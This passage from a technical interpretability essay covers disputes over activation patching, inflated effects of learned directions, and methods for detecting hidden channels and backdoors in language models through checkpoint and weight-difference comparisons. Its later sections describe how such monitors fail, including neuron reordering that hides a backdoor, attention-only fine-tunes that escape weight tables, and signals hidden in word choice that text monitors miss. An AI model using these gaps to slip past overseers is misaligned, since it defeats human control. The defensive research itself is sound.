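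The direction in the residual stream passes these tests. The queries of the three name movers together read a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, and 91 percent of the direction's length lies in that subspace, compared with about half for a random direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because everything earlier components write at that token passes through it. Patching a subspace of what a head writes is closer to this recommendation than patching inside an MLP block.

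### Disagreement over the term "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a layer's natural activity varies in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful representation can have a component in those directions. In their view, if patching that component changes the output, this is a fact about the network's geometry.

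Wu and colleagues also argue that the check on the MLP direction would reject good explanations. In the three-neuron network, the part of the third neuron's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with it keeps only 20 percent of the effect. That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Patching with the vector rescaled to length 1 keeps the whole effect, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the drop larger. The corresponding part of the misleading direction also keeps the whole effect when rescaled, because a network with one output responds only along one line, (0, 2, 1), and rescaling makes the two parts the same vector. The check therefore cannot separate good from bad directions in this network, but it is more informative in a real MLP block, which has hundreds of output dimensions. Makelov and colleagues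 acknowledge that the roles in their small example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction look like the faithful one.

Another objection concerns the metric. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the model solves the task more than 90 percent of the time. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage without any change in the model's behaviour. For example, if the probabilities of the two names move from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.5025 and 0.4975, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent.

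Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several components often share a signal, so one of them may matter without changing the prediction by itself. The reply's own experiments support this. DAS had zero accuracy on each individual head in layer 8, and less than 20 percent on heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, although both are well-established inhibition heads. On the combined output of the layer's heads, it reached about 48 percent. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. The effect of patching the whole MLP block is better evidence that the block contributes little.

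Both groups agree that the block carries hardly any information about name position, so they mainly dispute how to describe a patch that works there anyway. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper with Makelov, Lange and colleagues. *An Interpretability Illusion for Subspace Activation Patching*, as that version is titled, still uses the word "illusion".

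Merullo and colleagues applied the same two measures to the inhibition channels they found by splitting heads into single directions. Patching these channels between similar IOI sentences decreased the logit difference by 97.5 percent and gave an interchange accuracy of 35 percent. Makelov and colleagues got 111.5 and 45.1 percent by patching the stream direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive. Patching the channels thus removes nearly all of the model's average preference for the right name, but usually does not change its prediction.

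This result is more convincing than a similar score from DAS would be, because the directions come from the heads' weights and were not trained to change the output. It still doesn't show how much of the heads' signal the channels carry. To measure that, we would need to compare the effect of patching the channels with the effect of patching the same heads' full outputs.

### When a part does more than the whole

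In the IOI table, the learned direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the states on the two inputs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the state. To first order (ignoring curvature), patching along a unit direction $d$ changes the output by

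$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

The sum of these effects over a complete set of perpendicular directions is $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

In a two-dimensional example with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, which is (0.924, 0.383), changes it by $1.307 \times 0.924 = 1.207$. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207, and the two effects add up to 1.

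The halfway direction has a larger effect because its patch also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the real change of input does not change. When we patch the whole state, the perpendicular part cancels that movement. The larger effect therefore does not mean that the direction isolates the relevant information better. If $w$ were (0, 1), patching the whole state would do nothing, but patching along the halfway direction would still change the output by 0.5. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network has the same form.

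If the output responds along essentially one direction for all inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have, relative to the whole state, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between that response direction and the average change in state. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output. At that angle, a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

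A method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS from the same starting points with different objectives, at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state is equivalent to switching the entire input. The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards maximizing the probability of the new answer. Directions trained with it had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly could, and the median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the effect of switching the input typically came within about 3 percent of it.

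The same thing happens deeper in the network. In six models with up to about a billion parameters, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and text region. At 4,300 of these places, whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, although the learned effects there were mostly small. Much of the excess depends on attention, because a learned direction can make later heads attend to the patched token when the real change in state would not. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed 58 percent of the total excess. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each place removed most of it.

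Directions taken from weights are not trained on an objective of this kind. But a researcher who tests all 64 singular directions of a head and reports the one with the largest effect can favour directions with inflated effects in much the same way. A simple check is to patch the other 63 directions together. If they move the output the opposite way, the reported direction's effect is larger than the head's own contribution.

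### A reporting check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect $e$ with the effect of whole-state patching at the same place:

1. Patch the whole state there and measure the effect. Then patch it together with one other region of the text in the same layer, and measure how much it adds to the other region's effect. Choose the option with the larger effect on training examples, and report its effect on test examples, $G^*$, with a confidence interval.
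2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If its interval lies entirely above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and do not count it as stronger evidence that the network uses this place.
3. If $e$ is clearly positive but $G^*$ is not, do not treat $e$ as evidence that the network uses this place.

In every case, they also recommend measuring $e$ again with later attention patterns held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of test inputs.

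In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review whose two opinion words switch between positive and negative. Intervening with cross-entropy DAS at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 86 percent of the effect of switching the whole review. Patching the whole state there produced only about 10 percent, so the DAS effect was 8.5 times as large. With attention held fixed, the DAS effect fell to 9 percent.

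A ratio near 1 does not prove that a direction is the one the network uses, since the misleading direction in the three-neuron network has a ratio of exactly 1. A whole-state effect of zero is also inconclusive, because two real signals may cancel. For a subspace shared by a writer and a reader, the closest equivalent of $G^*$ is the effect of patching the writer's entire output into that reader alone, measured on the same pairs of inputs.

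## Watching a model for hidden channels

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can have another model check that text for signs of trouble. This works only if the important steps appear in the text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. For example, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

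Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated. The trend will probably continue. An OpenAI study by Pachocki and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models reason better without written steps if their base model is better at predicting text.

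Reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's text still has to pass between its components. A hidden channel is a route that overseers haven't identified and the visible text doesn't reveal, through which one part of the model influences another. Overlap measures might help find such channels because they don't require guessing a channel's purpose.

Wang's method selects more than a thousand connections between heads even in GPT-2 small, and researchers have explained only a tiny fraction of them, so an alarm for every unexplained connection would be useless. It is more practical to look for connections that have changed since someone last examined the model.

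### Comparing two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Comparing a new checkpoint with a trusted one would take four steps:

1. Score every ordered pair of components in the trusted checkpoint, on every route.
2. Prepare the new checkpoint's weights in the same way, score them, and subtract the old scores.
3. Measure the same changes between ordinary checkpoints, and rank the new changes against them, with a correction for false discoveries.
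4. Check whether the top-ranked connections carry signals on real inputs, then intervene on them.

No published study appears to have carried out this whole procedure. Researchers have tried parts of it, but not to find a channel deliberately planted between two components.

The best ordinary checkpoints for step 3 would be copies of the trusted model that someone has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) with harmless data. Suppose we have 30 of them. The lowest possible $p$-value for any one connection is then 1/31, which is far above the strictest cutoff for 28,512 connections at a 5 percent false discovery rate, about 0.000002. We can instead test the model as a whole. For each copy, we divide each connection's change by its usual variation and record only the largest result. If the new checkpoint's largest result exceeds all 30 of these, the $p$-value for the whole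 model is 1/31, or about 3 percent.

Comparing scores can also miss a change completely. Suppose a writer stops using one direction that the reader reads and starts using another with the same gain. The composition score stays the same even though the reader now receives something different. Comparing the matrix products avoids this problem. If training changes the reader from $R$ to $R + \Delta R$ and the writer from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, their product changes by

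$$R\,\Delta W + \Delta R\,W + \Delta R\,\Delta W$$

The term $R\,\Delta W$ is large if the writer has started to write along directions the reader already read. The term $\Delta R\,W$ is large if the reader has started to read directions the writer already wrote along. The last term covers directions that are new to both. In the example, only $R\,\Delta W$ is nonzero, and its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{2}$ times the norm of the part of the product that disappeared.

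This subtraction makes sense only if both checkpoints use the same coordinates for the stream. That is a reasonable assumption if one was trained from the other, but not if they were trained separately.

### How much connections change in ordinary training

The best evidence on ordinary change comes from Wang, who scored all pairs of heads at several public checkpoints of two Pythia models. The table shows the percentages of pairs that scored at least two standard deviations above and below the level expected from random rotation. Before training, both are 2 to 3 percent.

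| Model and training step | Keys, above / below | Queries, above / below | Values, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160M, 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160M, 64,000 | 52 / 26 | 68 / 15 | 25 / 60 |
| Pythia-160M, 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
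| Pythia-2.8B, 128,000 | 56 / 13 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 143,000 (final) | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

On the query and key routes, strong overlap appears before avoidance, where heads overlap less than random ones would. By step 1,000, 61 to 84 percent of query and key connections overlap more than chance would predict, and none overlap less. Avoidance appears on these routes between steps 1,000 and 4,000, but on the smaller model's value route it has already begun by step 1,000.

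An early checkpoint would be a poor reference because ordinary training later changes a large share of the connections. The percentages are much more stable late in training, and none changes by more than one point over the last 15,000 steps of Pythia-2.8B.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that individual connections are stable. If 500 pairs rose above the threshold while another 500 fell below it, the percentages would stay the same. Wang reports only the shares and typical scores of whole groups, but step 3 depends on how much each pair moved. Fine-tuning may also change connections differently than the last stretch of pretraining did.

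Wang also found that two files in the public repository for Pythia-2.8B, labelled as steps 0 and 16,000, contain the finished model's weights. Comparing either with the finished model would suggest that training had changed nothing, so it is worth checking that two checkpoints have different weights.

### The smallest channel a score can detect

Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small share exactly one direction, which holds a share $p$ of the reader's squared gain and $q$ of the writer's. If their other directions are random and perpendicular to the shared one, the weighted-cosine identity gives an expected squared composition score of $pq + (1-p)(1-q)/(d-1)$. Subtracting the chance level of $1/d$ leaves

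$$\frac{(pd-1)(qd-1)}{d(d-1)}$$

With $d = 768$ and a thousandth of the squared gain on each side, this is about $10^{-7}$. Randomly rotating two heads with 64 equal gains gives the score a standard deviation of about $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, almost 300 times as much, so the score can't reveal the channel. The table shows how the result depends on the share when both heads spread the rest of their gain evenly.

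| Share of squared gain on each side | Change in squared composition score | In random standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.003 |
| 1% | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.9 |
| 1.6% (1/64) | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 7.8 |
| 5% | $2.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | 83 |

The projection kernel ignores gain, so it rises by 0.84, or 7.8 random standard deviations, in every row. A single checkpoint would rarely reveal the channel, because trained heads vary far more than random ones. Among the key connections in GPT-2 small, Wang found a median composition $z$-score of 16 for those above chance and −8 for those below. A shift of 7.8 is small compared with such differences. Comparing a pair with its own earlier score removes the differences between pairs. The smallest detectable shift then depends on how much that pair's score normally drifts, which nobody seems to have measured.

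The figure of 0.84 is also close to the best case for the kernel. A head in GPT-2 small already writes along 64 directions, so fine-tuning can't simply add a 65th. It can only tilt the existing ones. Suppose a writer has 64 equal gains of 1, and training adds a component with gain $\epsilon$ along a direction that the reader reads, using one of the writer's existing input directions. The corresponding write direction tilts, and its squared cosine with the new direction becomes

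$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{1 + \epsilon^2}$$

If the new component holds a thousandth of the writer's squared gain, $\epsilon^2$ is about 0.064. The squared cosine is then 0.06, and the kernel rises by about half a random standard deviation. For the full rise of 0.84, the shared direction would have to replace an existing one almost completely. This takes little change only if the existing direction has a very small gain.

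Looking at the change in the weights, $\Delta W$, works much better in this example. If the new component is the only change, $\Delta W$ writes only along the shared direction, however small $\epsilon$ is. If the reader has 64 equal gains, the squared composition score between the reader and $\Delta W$ is 1/64, which is 12 times the chance level and about 65 random standard deviations above it. But a real fine-tune changes many directions, so the channel still has to stand out from the other changes.

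### Monitoring through changes in the weights

Researchers have used weight changes mainly to look for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the input switches on. A backdoor differs from a hidden channel, but it probably relies on new or altered communication between components. Researchers can also plant backdoors and measure how often they find them.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor for fine-tuned models. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP block, and subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. While the model runs, the monitor measures the cosine between each token's activation and each direction. It records the highest and lowest values on ordinary conversations, and flags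 an input if any token's cosine falls outside this range.

After $n - 1$ ordinary inputs, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the expected rate of false alarms is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1 percent would take about 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may set new extremes on many directions at once.

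The table shows how often the monitor flagged the relevant inputs by the end of the model's response, and how often it flagged ordinary conversations. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that learns small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Fine-tuned models | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA (five types) | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
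| Backdoors added by training all weights (three types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors added through poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Models trained to forget a topic (three models) | 36–95% | 0.7–1.8% |

These are strong results for a method that needs no examples of the trigger. The 67 percent comes from a single LoRA model. Zhong and Raghunathan believe this result was weaker because the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the activations they caused were already within the monitor's normal range. The monitor did much better with different trigger words. It would also miss a channel that was active while it was learning its normal range, and no monitor of this kind can flag a channel that is never active on the inputs it checks.

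*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a way to look for backdoors without running text through the model. The backdoor made a small code-writing model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, listed the words that the changes affected most, and compared the changes with those in 22 to 30 clean fine-tunes. GPT-6 Astra then read the results and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 models with the backdoor (85 percent) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 percent).

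This is close to the ranking in step 3, except that it compares words instead of pairs of components. It also shows that the size of a change isn't enough to identify a backdoor. In one backdoored model, the revealing row had an unusualness score of 9.9, while the highest scores ranged from 5.8 to 14.2 when Bulut compared each clean model with the other clean models. The row revealed the backdoor because it showed that the model had become more likely to write "invalid" where it should have written "test". A list of changed connections between heads wouldn't include words like these, so finding a suspicious connection would depend much more on the follow-up tests.

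Looking only at the strongest directions of the change can also miss a lot. In three models Bulut examined during development, the top 16 directions held 15 to 19 percent of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's MLP output matrix. These directions showed both address endings, old and new, in only 10 of 17 backdoored models, so Bulut added a table that covers the whole change to the last MLP block.

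In two tests with LoRA, which changed only attention weights, that table was empty and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 backdoored models. When given a comparison of the two models' output probabilities on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 41 of those 48, and 46 of the 47 backdoored models whose fine-tuning had changed all layers. For this backdoor, running the model was at least as effective as reading the weights.

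A backdoor may leave no trace on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Two made the model bring up whales, one in response to a fixed string and the other in response to any prompt about classical music. The researchers translated the strongest directions of each weight change into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how later layers transform each direction. They did the same with changes in activations and outputs. In 11 of 12 settings, their best weight-based method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour in its top ten.

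Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions that rarely gave such words any probability unless the trigger was present. For the whale backdoor with the fixed string, the best rank of a whale-related word fell from 1 to 8,582 in the output comparison but stayed at 1 in the weight-based list. They had to know which words to look for, so these ranks are not detection rates.

Their weight-based method examines only the matrices that write to the stream, so it finds nothing if fine-tuning changes only the matrices that read from it. In effect, it leaves $\Delta R\,W$ out of the formula for the change in a pair's product. A method that compared pairs would include that term, which is probably the best reason to develop one.

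Reordering the neurons inside an MLP block doesn't change what the model computes, but it also hid the backdoor. A comparison of neuron pairs would have the same problem unless it first matched each neuron with its earlier version. For attention heads, the QK and OV matrices are the same however a head arranges its 64 internal dimensions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried using the reading matrices alone to find the trigger rather than the behaviour. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method had found tokens that the model learned to read, whether or not they led to harmful behaviour. The ordinary fine-tunes in step 3 should therefore use the same kinds of prompts as the model under review, because otherwise a new subject in the training data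 could look like a hidden channel.

### Channels that pair scores miss

Even a perfect comparison of pairs would miss some channels, such as a code that depends on the model's nonlinear steps. Normalisation rescales the whole stream vector, so a component can affect a reader without writing anything along the directions it reads. Suppose the centred stream vector has length 10, and a writer adds a perpendicular vector of the same length. The total length becomes 14.1, so everything else that later components read is 29 percent smaller after normalisation. The writer could send a signal to a reader by switching this write on and off, even though their composition score is zero.

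Overlap scores can also miss a nonlinear code even when they detect the directions it uses. For example, a block of neurons might respond only when two signals have opposite signs. The scores would show that the block reads both directions, but not that the message is in the combination. If both directions were already in use for other purposes, the scores might not change at all.

Pair scores also miss routes through several components, because they cover only direct connections. GPT-2 small has 9,504 ordered pairs of heads but 380,160 chains of three heads in successively later layers, and over 10 million chains of four. We can score a chain of heads linked through their values by multiplying the matrices along it. This isn't possible if the chain passes through an MLP block, because the block's output depends on which neurons are active.

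The scores also don't show how information moves between tokens. A head can write a signal at one token that another head reads hundreds of tokens later, and whether this happens depends on attention patterns that change with every input. A model can also send a signal through its own text, by choosing one of two equally natural words and reading it back when it processes the next token. This route passes through the model's output and embedding matrices, which most components use, so no pair of components would stand out. A monitor that reads the text might not detect that the choice of word carried a signal.

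The largest full map covers Pythia-6.9B, with about 134 billion possible connections. Wang computed it in 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so computing power isn't yet the main obstacle. Almost all of these connections are between pairs of neurons. A model with twice as many layers, each twice as wide, would have about 16 times as many neuron pairs, and each pair would take twice as long to score. This suggests a run of roughly six hours on the same hardware, if it had enough memory.

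Checking the results is harder. Wang tested the head maps only against copying, and memory limits ruled out freezing a community of heads in Pythia-6.9B. It would therefore make sense to try the whole procedure on a small model first. Researchers could train two heads of GPT-2 small to pass a signal that the output doesn't reveal, fine-tune 30 clean copies on the same prompts, and see where the planted connection ranks. Repeating this with weaker and weaker signals would replace the theoretical detection limit with a measured one.
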